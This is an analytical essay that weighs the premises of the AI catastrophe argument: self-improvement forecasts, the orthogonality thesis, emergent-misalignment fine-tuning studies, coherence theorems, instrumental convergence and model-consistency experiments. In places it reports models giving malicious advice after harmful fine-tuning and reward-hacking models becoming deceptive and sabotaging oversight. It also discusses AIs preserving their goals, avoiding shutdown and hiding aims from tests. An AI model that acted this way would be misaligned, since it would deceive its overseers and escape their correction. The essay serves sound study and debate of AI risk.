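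Seven weeks later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its growing capabilities, as quoted in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements may be compatible, because the article describes recursive self-improvement as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors, and such help can be valuable without measurably changing the overall pace. The situation may also have changed since October. But Kavukcuoglu made the remark in an interview and gave no figures, so the October finding is better evidence for the period it covers.

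Epoch AI tested whether AI can do the inventive part of AI research alone. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), agents tried to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published, which trains a model on its own earlier mistakes. The models had never seen it. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and their best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. The test covered only one technique, and its standard was demanding, since most human research projects would also fail to match a published success. Still, the result suggests that AI in October was much better at speeding up human researchers than at replacing them.

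Anthropic and Google may simply differ, or they may be measuring different things. Overall, AI is likely already speeding up AI research in at least one leading company, probably by less than a factor of two. This is good evidence for the self-improvement premise but much weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion, because we can't infer from one year at a faster pace how returns will change as AI improves.

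### Forecasts

Several forecasters nevertheless expect the acceleration to compound. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's finding implies superintelligence within a year. On November 10 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The authors also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

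Their main reason is the estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. The forecast therefore doesn't independently confirm METR's finding, and if nostalgebraist's explanation is right, much of the reason for the change disappears. The forecast also assumes a value for *r* at levels of capability nobody has observed.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Dwarkesh Patel published on November 27, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a later median date of 2040 for full automation. He saw about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. That is well below the AI Futures Project's estimate, but still high for something barely two years away.

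## Testing whether high intelligence can go with any goal

If AI comes to exceed the best humans, the outcome depends on what it tries to achieve. According to the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) set out in *The Superintelligent Will*, an agent could in principle have "more or less any final goal", whether it is very intelligent or not. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and one of Bostrom's examples is counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Some people hope that a mind clever enough to prove the deepest theorems would also see that it is wrong to kill everyone, but according to the thesis, nobody can rely on this.

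The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system couldn't hold a very complicated goal in memory, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

### Three supports

The oldest support for the thesis comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone can't make anyone act. Someone who believes that a glass contains poison will avoid it only if they also want to live. If Hume was right, an AI could learn every fact without acquiring a new final goal. Bostrom adds that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. An AI might have a desire strong enough to override any belief that motivated it to act differently, or it might become very intelligent without forming beliefs that motivate action.

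Another support is a set of recipes for building such minds. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a restricted version of the thesis, which leaves out goals that are too complex to use and goals about the agent's own intelligence. The easiest case is an AI with an explicit utility function, because a programmer could replace the function and leave the planning machinery alone. Neural networks and people don't work like that, so Armstrong offers other constructions. One uses an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world:

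1. Take a human-level AI with some goal G.
2. Let it ask the Oracle what would follow from each action it could take.
3. Let it choose the action that achieves the most of G.

Together, the Oracle and the AI connected to it are then a superintelligent agent with goal G. Anyone who denies the thesis must hold that nobody could build an Oracle, or that it would stop working when someone connected it to an AI with the wrong goal. Armstrong adds that they must also hold that a society with a million years, huge resources and a strong motive would fail to build a capable AI with that goal.

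These constructions make the thesis very plausible, though the Oracle has to answer honestly. Another of Armstrong's constructions, in which a committee of human-level AIs supervises a superintelligence, fails if the superintelligence can trick any committee. So Armstrong claims only to have made the thesis more likely for AI that people could build, not to have proved it.

The remaining support is the contrast between prediction and steering. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares sum it up as "Accuracy converges; steering does not." Suppose Alice likes pepperoni pizza and Bob likes pineapple. They can agree completely about what is in the box, but a pineapple pizza is a success for Bob and a failure for Alice. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that more data and computing power may be enough to correct an AI's mistaken predictions but won't automatically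 correct its goal, and that a more capable AI with the wrong goal is better at achieving it.

### How much of this is definition

The goal-achievement definition makes the thesis nearly true by definition, because it measures success at whatever the goal is. AIXI, for example, works with any reward signal. (Strictly, an AI that cared only about sand might score badly on Legg and Hutter's formula, because it would ignore the tester's rewards.)

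Bostrom similarly uses "intelligence" for skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares normally about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but Bostrom answers that the man could still be a superb planner. So anyone who objects that a truly intelligent being would never want to count sand is probably using "intelligent" in a different sense.

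This protects the thesis from many objections, but it leaves a factual question open. A system would need many abilities to outdo humans at science, persuasion and strategy, and we can't learn from a definition whether a real system could acquire them all without its goals changing.

### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the risk argument to two premises. The control premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and that humans could not control it. The goals premise is the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

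The control premise is plausible if "intelligence" means *general* intelligence, the kind humans have, but more of it. The goals premise is plausible if it means *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. The conclusion doesn't follow if the argument switches between these meanings, so Müller and Cannon try using the same one throughout.

If both premises refer to general intelligence, the goals premise becomes doubtful. People can reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones. Someone whose parents had taught them to live for counting sand could come to see that as a waste, and a mind far more intelligent than ours should be able to do the same.

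If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence in both premises, the control premise becomes doubtful. AlphaGo is very good at finding means to a given goal, but it threatens nobody because it deals only with what happens on the board. A dangerous successor would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can think this far beyond the game wouldn't also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

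Müller and Cannon then consider two assumptions that might rescue the argument. One is relativism, the view that no goal is better than any other. An AI that reflected on its goals would then have nothing to discover, and the goals premise would hold even for general intelligence. They reply that people who warn about AI haven't stated or defended relativism, and that if it were true, human extinction would be bad only according to some people's ethics. The other assumption is that an AI could see that its goal was wrong and still not be moved to change it. They reply that philosophers dispute whether this is possible, and that an AI with no motivation at all might not be dangerous. They also think the argument would no longer need the orthogonality thesis if it made this assumption.

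### Häggström's reply

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström answers that all intelligence is instrumental. He distinguishes being able to consider a thought from accepting it. A superintelligent Go player could consider any thought that people can, including the thought that keeping promises is better than breaking them. But he argues that more intelligence doesn't make a mind more likely to accept a false statement, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then the statement about promises is false when keeping them doesn't change the number of wins.

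Häggström also explains why reflection would rarely change a final goal. Suppose an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible wonders whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It can only compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to. Switching would usually lead to fewer, so it keeps its goal. But if a stronger AI threatened to destroy every paperclip it could find, and offered to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ of them if the first AI changed its goal, the first AI would switch because that would lead to more paperclips.

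Häggström's reply answers most of the objection. We can use "intelligence" in both premises to mean broad skill at achieving goals, including skill at ethical reasoning. A con artist may understand very well why people value honesty and use that understanding to deceive them. Being able to reason about ethics doesn't guarantee acting ethically, so the argument doesn't have to switch between two meanings of "intelligence".

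Müller and Cannon are still right that a high level of skill in one domain doesn't support the control premise. Häggström's explanation also assumes an agent with a single, settled final goal. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a paperclip AI couldn't discover a worthier goal, Häggström answered that an AI that did so had never had paperclips as its final goal. That is true only because of what "final goal" means. People don't seem to have a goal of this kind, and reflection sometimes changes their aims. If a real AI had a jumble of half-formed aims, reflection might change them a great deal too, and we couldn't predict the direction from the orthogonality thesis.

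### Would understanding morality change an AI's goals?

Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong regardless of what anyone wants. If they are right, a superintelligence might discover moral facts much as it discovers physical ones, and give up a terrible goal as a result. Kant held that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and a stronger motive to follow it.

Häggström shows that this hope requires three things. There must be an objective morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn it, and any such agent that learns it must act on it. Philosophers dispute all three. Suppose someone gives each a 60% chance, assuming that the ones before it are true. The chance of all three is then 0.6³, or about 22%. If this person would otherwise put the risk from AI at 20%, accounting for that chance lowers it to about 16%.

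Even an AI that followed the true morality might not spare us. Häggström cites a passage in *Superintelligence* where Bostrom supposes that pleasure is the only thing of moral value. A perfectly moral AI would then have reason to turn all available matter, including human brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram.

Armstrong argues against the idea that all superintelligences would end up with the same morality. For this to be true, designers with other goals would have to fail every time they tried to prevent it, even if they knew about the problem. Armstrong also lists scientists whose ethics ranged from humanitarian to monstrous, including Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare programme and experimented on prisoners. A moral realist can reply that Ishii was not intelligent enough, and that moral motivation appears only well above the human level. Nobody can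 rule that out, but nothing in the human record suggests such a threshold.

Häggström credits Armstrong with a middle position, in which an AI's goals might change as it reflects and settle at one of a few end points. Designers would then have less freedom than the orthogonality thesis suggests, and would need to start the AI near a good end point.

### Possible, likely, and produced by training

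Discussions of the thesis often run together three claims:

- **Possibility:** a superintelligence with terrible goals could exist.
- **Likelihood:** if people build a superintelligence, it will probably have terrible goals.
- **Training:** the methods that companies use now will give it such goals.

The orthogonality thesis supports only the possibility claim. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that the thesis is about what is logically possible, and that giving a superintelligence some chosen goal might be hard in practice. Armstrong writes that the thesis matters to AI designers mainly as a warning that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that writers defend the modest claim and then rely on a much bolder one, which makes hostile AI seem more likely than the arguments justify. This is a fair criticism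 of anyone who treats the thesis as a forecast, but it doesn't apply to Yudkowsky and Soares, who make a separate argument about training.

People sometimes try to show that an AI would probably be very unlike us, and not just that it could be, by arguing that most possible minds are very unlike ours. Bostrom asks readers to picture every possible mind as a point in a space, with all human minds in one small cluster, where even the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill would be close neighbours. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a blog commentary, adds that superintelligences could occupy "far more alien, and far more disturbing, regions".

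The vastness of the space of possible minds is a good reason not to assume that an AI will have human motives, but we can't get a probability from it without knowing how developers search the space. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10¹⁴³ possible strings of 100 characters, and practically all of them are gibberish. Yet 100 characters copied from a library book will almost certainly make sense, because authors don't choose letters at random. Developers don't choose minds at random either, since they train models on human writing and then reward behaviour that people approve of.

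Bostrom also thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating digits of pi, than one with human-like values. That was plausible for hand-written programs. But training on human text has made it fairly easy to get human-like answers about values, while developers still have no reliable way to install any single final goal.

A better argument counts only the minds that would pass the developers' training and tests. An AI that wants to help people and an AI that wants to be left running might behave identically while people are watching, so good behaviour doesn't show which one the developers have built. This is a serious worry, but we need experiments to find out which of these minds training tends to produce.

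### Do values vary freely in language models?

At first sight, language models are evidence against the idea that goals vary independently of intelligence. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. More capable models had more similar preferences and tended to be more averse to gaining power by coercion. *Value Portrait* (2025) found that most of 44 models prioritized benevolence, security and self-direction.

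Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models' values converge because developers train them on overlapping data. If so, the convergence reflects human writing, not intelligence in general. The shared values also aren't all reassuring. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models at all. Models learn facts and values together from human text, so their answers normally have to be both correct and good. This is a reasonable description of how models behave by default. To find out how firmly a model's values and abilities are connected, researchers need to change the values and see whether the abilities survive.

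Work on emergent misalignment comes close to testing this. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) extended this to bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. They then gave each copy 44 unrelated prompts. Only the copies trained on incorrect answers became broadly misaligned. One trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank.

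In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying coherent 99% of the time. Coherence is only a partial test of ability, but these results make it hard to believe that a model must have good values to be competent.

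However, the values didn't vary freely, because training on one kind of bad behaviour also produced others. Wang and colleagues attribute this to characters that a model learns from human text. A malicious or sarcastic character would give bad medical advice, so training on such advice strengthens that character, who also behaves badly in other situations. They found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. If they are right, changing a language model's values is more like switching between characters found in human writing than choosing any values at all. It would then be much easier to produce a villain this way than an agent whose goal is to count grains of sand.

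In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the persona explanation. They measured how far each of 822 prompts was from the harmful training data in the original model's internal representation. The closer a prompt was, the more evil the answers became after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil across 12 combinations of model and data. They averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best-performing layer of each model, and both choices make the correlation look stronger. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. These results suggest that the training changed behaviour mostly on questions similar to the training data, and did not give the model a new character.

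Other recent work also finds that emergent misalignment is inconsistent. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that it varied between questions and that the model's internal activity before the harmful training partly predicted where it would appear. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that it depended heavily on minor properties of the data. In those experiments, the length of the answers largely explained why a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once. This is a reason for caution about a similar result from Wang and colleagues, who almost eliminated misalignment with 120 examples of secure code.

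On either explanation, developers can make a capable model behave much worse without making it incoherent, which modestly supports the possibility claim. The experiments provide less evidence about the training claim, because the researchers chose harmful data on purpose. Still, training could cause misalignment by accident. Wang and colleagues found mild misalignment when only a quarter of the health answers were wrong. Their models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks also became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, though not broadly misaligned. All of these tests measure behaviour in short exchanges or set tasks, so they can't show whether a model has a final goal, let alone one it would keep pursuing if it had the power to achieve it.

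## Testing whether intelligent systems pursue goals consistently

An AI with terrible goals is much less dangerous if it often abandons them. The risk argument therefore needs the coherence premise, which holds that more intelligent systems act more like agents that consistently pursue a fixed set of goals. The formal support for this premise comes from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice.

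### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out what it takes for an agent's choices between gambles to be consistent. They called the gambles lotteries. The theorem has four axioms:

- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
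- **Independence:** an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a coin flip between X and Z to a coin flip between Y and Z, and likewise at any other odds.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if we can give each outcome a number, its utility, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

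$$EU(L) = \sum_i p_i \, u(x_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that lottery $L$ leads to outcome $x_i$, and $u(x_i)$ is the utility of that outcome.

Suppose Ann prefers coffee to tea and tea to water. We can set the utility of coffee at 1 and of water at 0. If Ann is indifferent between getting tea for sure and a 70% chance of coffee (with water otherwise), tea has a utility of 0.7. We can then predict choices we have not observed. An even chance of coffee or tea has an expected utility of 0.85, so Ann will prefer it to an 80% chance of coffee (with water otherwise), which has an expected utility of 0.8.

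The theorem describes agents that satisfy the axioms, but doesn't show that intelligent agents will satisfy them. The usual argument that they will is the money pump.

### A money pump

Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a cent to swap any of these for one it prefers. It starts with A.

1. A trader offers C in exchange for A and a cent. The AI accepts, because it prefers C to A.
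2. The trader offers B for C and a cent. The AI accepts, because it prefers B to C.
3. The trader offers A for B and a cent. The AI accepts, because it prefers A to B.

The AI has A again and is three cents poorer. After a thousand rounds it has lost $30. Proponents of the coherence premise argue that a highly intelligent AI would not waste resources like this, so its preferences must satisfy the axioms.

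An AI that looks ahead could escape this pump. Suppose it knows all three offers in advance and knows that the trader will leave as soon as the AI refuses one. Once it has C, it can see that accepting B would lead to the third swap and leave it with A, which it likes less than C. So it keeps C, having paid one cent for something it preferred. Philosophers have designed more elaborate pumps to exploit agents that look ahead, and Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book has one for each axiom.

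### Agents that don't compare everything

For about fifteen years, AI safety writers had cited "coherence theorems" that supposedly prove an agent will sometimes do worse than it could, by its own standards, unless it maximises expected utility. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (2023) examined the theorems and found none that proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't involve losses. The Dutch book arguments show that an agent with inconsistent probabilities will accept bets that are certain to lose money, but they restrict only its beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

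Completeness is the weak point. Someone might be unable to choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. It probably wouldn't, so they have what philosophers call a preferential gap, which violates completeness.

A money pump can exploit gaps too. The owner of the egg and the dollar might swap them for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer. But the owner's preferences don't require either swap. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. An owner who follows it won't trade the album for the egg alone after giving up the egg and the dollar. If an agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades, this policy protects it from every money pump for completeness and never makes it act against its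 preferences. Gustafsson's pumps for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they don't work against such an agent either.

This refutes the claim that avoiding waste requires maximising expected utility. It is less reassuring about AI risk, because an agent with a few gaps in its preferences could still pursue everything it does prefer very persistently. A gap would help most if it concerned something like being shut down, since an AI that didn't prefer to keep running might not give up anything to avoid shutdown.

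### Utility functions that fit any behaviour

Maximising expected utility also doesn't require having goals in the ordinary sense. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Shah shows this by constructing a utility function for any agent. The function assigns a utility of 1 to whatever the agent would do after each possible history of the world, and 0 to anything else. The agent maximises this function perfectly, even if all it does is twitch.

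The AI that lost three cents may have wanted to make that series of trades. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and back also ends up where they started, but they have had a holiday. The trades are wasteful only if we assume that the AI cares about what it ends up with, and the theorem doesn't include that assumption.

Shah argues only against inferring goals from intelligence. People might still build AI that pursues goals because they want things done, and that is a much better reason to expect goal-directed AI than the theorem is.

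### Pressure towards consistency

Grace (2021) replies in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence arguments can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out. An observer can always invent a utility function that fits an agent's behaviour, but what matters is whether that behaviour suits the agent's actual preferences.

Grace imagines an assistant bot that agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. The bot then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership that seems no better than the $5 one. If the bot wants its user to have money, it has a reason to change how it makes such choices. Its developers also have a reason to change it, and bots that waste less money will tend to win its customers.

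Grace expects such corrections to leave an agent similar to what it was, but less wasteful. An agent that treated a red ball as worth anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on about twelve, and is unlikely to develop an unrelated desire. It will then pursue balls more effectively. Grace does not conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed, because nobody knows how strong the pressure toward consistency is. Humans have been under it for hundreds of thousands of years and still make inconsistent choices.

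The pressure toward consistency may be stronger in AI training. Reinforcement learning rewards results, so a model that keeps undoing its own work on a programming task will score worse than one that doesn't. But training only removes inconsistencies that lower the score. Grace points out that an agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and at ten on other days isn't inconsistent. Similarly, an AI could aim for working code when asked to program and good advice when asked for advice, without having any goal that covers both. So this is a good argument for expecting AI to become persistent within tasks, but a weak one for expecting it to have a single goal across them.

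### Instrumental convergence

Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012 argued for instrumental convergence, the thesis that most goals give an AI reason to seek some of the same things. Bostrom lists survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. An AI that only wants to calculate digits of pi will calculate more of them if it stays switched on, keeps that goal and has more computers. This could bring it into conflict with people, who might switch it off and who use energy and materials that could go into computers. Proponents use the thesis to predict such conflict without knowing an AI's exact goal.

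Gallow answers in *Instrumental Divergence* that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, but few people try to become billionaires, because trying takes a lot of time and usually fails. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would have reason not to acquire a data centre first, because doing so would delay the delivery.

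Gallow then tests the thesis mathematically. Sia, an imaginary superintelligence, has desires that nobody knows. Gallow represents this by giving every way the world could turn out a random number for how much Sia wants it, independently of all the others. Sia always takes the option with the highest expected value. Given any two options, Sia turns out to be equally likely to prefer either, even if one of them is to seize power. But when there are more options, or several choices in a row, three biases appear:

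- **Leaving less to chance.** An act with many possible results has an expected value that averages many random numbers, so it usually comes out near the middle and is seldom the best.
- **Keeping its desires.** Suppose Sia can keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will make it take the first prize. Keeping them gives Sia the better of two outcomes, whereas changing them gives it only one. If all three outcomes have values drawn from the same distribution, Sia keeps its desires two times in three.
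- **Keeping options open.** Suppose one of ten prizes appears each day and taking a prize ends the game. The first prize is the best of the ten only one time in ten, so Sia waits on the first day nine times in ten.

A bias towards more choices can lead an agent to risk its survival. If playing Russian roulette leads to further choices and the safe option leads to none, Sia is more likely to play, despite a one-in-six chance of dying. Gallow finds no general bias towards resources, technology or better thinking, and concludes that the biases give at most weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

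Gallow's assumption that Sia's desires are random is extreme, because it means that knowing how much Sia wants a million paperclips would not help us predict how much it wants a million and one. An AI trained to earn money or finish projects would value similar outcomes similarly, and money and computing power would help with many of its goals. So Gallow's result defeats the claim that convergence follows from rationality alone, whatever the goals are. It is much weaker evidence that the goals produced by training would be safe.

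Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that defenders of the thesis need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that existing accounts don't support their conclusion. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue one of its goals. They may be right about rationality, but an AI that plans by predicting consequences could still act to prevent its current goal from being changed.

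### Evidence that preferences become more consistent

Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, and tested how consistent each model's choices were with one another. They put each question to a model repeatedly, swapped the order of the options, and counted how often the model chose each one.

One test measured how often models had the circular preferences that a money pump exploits. Three outcomes form three pairs, so there are eight possible patterns of choice, two of which are circular. A model that chose at random would therefore have circular preferences 25% of the time, but the largest models had them less than 1% of the time.

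Mazeika and colleagues also fitted a utility function to each model's choices and found that it predicted other choices more accurately in larger models. More capable models came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes, even when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves. For example, the value they gave to a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the average of the values they gave to wins by particular Democrats. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility over 60% of the time.

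This is fairly strong evidence that large models rank outcomes consistently when asked to. Averaging over both orders of the options hides some inconsistency, though, because it makes a model that always picks the first option look indifferent. The questions were also short and hypothetical, so the answers had no consequences for the models, and consistent answers could simply reflect the human writing the models learned from.

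The results on instrumental convergence are mixed. Larger models gave lower ratings to futures in which their own strong preferences had been reversed, as one would expect of agents that want to keep their goals. The models also moderately favoured outcomes that would give an AI power without coercion, but more capable models did not favour them more strongly. The researchers say the ratings don't show that models actively resist changes to their values.

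### Evidence that mistakes become more random

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at what models do when they fail. A model with a wrong goal should fail in the same direction every time, while a "hot mess" should fail differently each time. They separated the two with a standard formula from statistics:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around their own average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 10 and a model tries four times:

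| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 14, 14, 14 | 14 | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| 10, 14, 10, 14 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 6, 14, 6, 14 | 10 | 0 | 16 | 100% |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. They generally collected at least 30 attempts per question and adapted the formula to each kind of task. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more of their error was random.

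Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain this. The researchers therefore split the attempts at each science question and software task into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent but succeeded about as often.

Larger models were not consistently more coherent. As Qwen3 models grew, their remaining errors became less random on easy general-knowledge questions but tended to become more random on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small models learned to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their ability to aim for the right point improved faster than their ability to move towards it steadily.

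Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are likely to look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. This conclusion goes further than the evidence in three ways.

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that is random (variance) rather than systematic (bias²), so it can rise while the model becomes more reliable. For example, if variance halves from 4 to 2 while bias² falls from 6 to 1, error-incoherence rises from 40% to 67%.

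The measure also covers only errors on tasks with a clear right answer, for which the researchers believe the training goals were sound. The risk argument is about cases where developers specify a training goal badly, and the researchers worry that in those cases consistent error would come to dominate as models improve.

Finally, random error is often easier to reduce than a wrong goal. Averaging several answers divides the variance by the number of answers but doesn't change the bias. If bias² is 2 and variance is 8, then 80% of the error is random, but averaging 16 answers cuts the variance to 0.5 and the random share to 20%. An AI can't average actions it has already taken, but it can often compare several plans before it acts. The models in the study are also old. The 27-hour time horizons that METR reported in November 2026 would be hard to explain unless models had become much better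 at noticing and correcting their own mistakes.

### How both findings can be right

Mazeika and colleagues averaged out the randomness in a model's answers to find its underlying preferences, while Hägele and colleagues measured that randomness. A model can have a stable ranking of outcomes and still be unreliable at bringing about the ones it prefers.

Small inconsistencies also add up over long tasks. A model that acts on its preferences 99% of the time will look almost perfectly consistent when tested on single choices. But if a task needs a hundred such choices in a row and the model can't correct a mistake, it will get through all of them only 37% of the time.

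Together, the studies support a weaker premise than the one the risk argument usually relies on. More capable models express more consistent preferences when asked, but their behaviour on the hardest problems isn't yet as consistent as those preferences.

### From long tasks to a single aim

Being good at long tasks does not show that an AI has one fixed aim, though people often infer this. A builder can spend three months on a kitchen, deal with every setback, and then start on somebody else's bathroom without caring about the kitchen any more. Finishing the kitchen took persistence, but the customer supplied the goal. Likewise, an AI that works on a program for 27 hours has shown that it can keep to a goal for that long, but not that it would have a goal of its own if nobody had assigned it one.

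Researchers could test whether an AI pursues goals consistently by giving it many unrelated tasks and looking for an outcome that keeps recurring even though nobody asked for it, such as the AI gaining extra computing power or copying itself to another machine.

| What the researchers do | If its goals come from the task | If it has one fixed aim |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from programming to accounting | Side effects change with the task | The same unrequested outcome recurs |
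| Block the AI's usual route to that outcome | It carries on with the task | It looks for another route |
| Make that outcome slow the task down | It gives the outcome up | It accepts the delay |

The researchers would have to repeat each task many times, as Hägele and colleagues did, to separate a consistent tendency from random mistakes. They would also need to rule out the possibility that the behavior is simply useful for the task. Extra computing power helps with many programming tasks, so an AI that acquires it during those tasks may only be trying to complete them. Acquiring it while proofreading a letter as well would be much more suspicious.

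If an AI kept producing the same outcome across all of these checks, that would be strong evidence that it has a fixed aim. Failing to find such an outcome would be weaker evidence that it has none, because an AI that recognised the test could hide its aim.

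## Weighing the charge that the assumptions are unexamined or serve interests

Some critics object to where the six premises came from, how carelessly people repeat them, or who benefits when the public believes them, but say little about whether the premises are true. A single sentence can mix several of these objections. In his 2025 essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, writes that the story of superintelligence has "very little to do with any scientific consensus" and comes from particular corridors of power.

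The first half of that charge is a checkable claim about what researchers think. In the 2024 survey of AI researchers, over half put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 10% or more. So researchers don't agree that catastrophe is coming, but the worry isn't confined to a few powerful people. The second half is about motive, which a survey of opinion can't settle. Other critics claim that the word "intelligence" contains value judgements that its users haven't noticed.

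Even if true, none of these claims would make a premise false, but each kind calls for a different response. If most papers on AI risk argue badly, a reader should stop relying on them. If a definition hides a value judgement, the reader can state the judgement openly and check whether the argument works without it. If a speaker has a motive to exaggerate, the reader has a reason to give that speaker's word less weight.

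### A review of 81 papers

The most systematic evidence about the literature comes from Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*. On 27 September 2024 they searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science for papers that mentioned AI together with existential risk, catastrophic risk or human extinction, and for papers on "rogue" or uncontrollable AI. The search returned 233 entries, which included 188 different papers. They kept 110 after reading the abstracts and 81 after reading the papers themselves.

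At least two of the three researchers read each paper, using a coding sheet based on three questions. They asked how the paper defined AI and connected it to existential risk, how it handled time and probability, and which material, economic and political conditions it discussed.

Bareis and colleagues found that many papers defined AI by comparing it with humans, or judged its progress by games and benchmarks. A "considerable proportion" linked loss of control to consciousness, sentience or similar mental states, often without evidence that machines could have them. One author wrote that AI would develop motivations as it became aware of its own mortality. Calculated dates and probabilities were very common. Almost no paper discussed the chips, investment and politics that AI development depends on. Bareis and colleagues conclude that the futures described in these papers are "wishful worries",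 a borrowed phrase for problems it would be nice to have, and that policymakers don't need to prioritize them.

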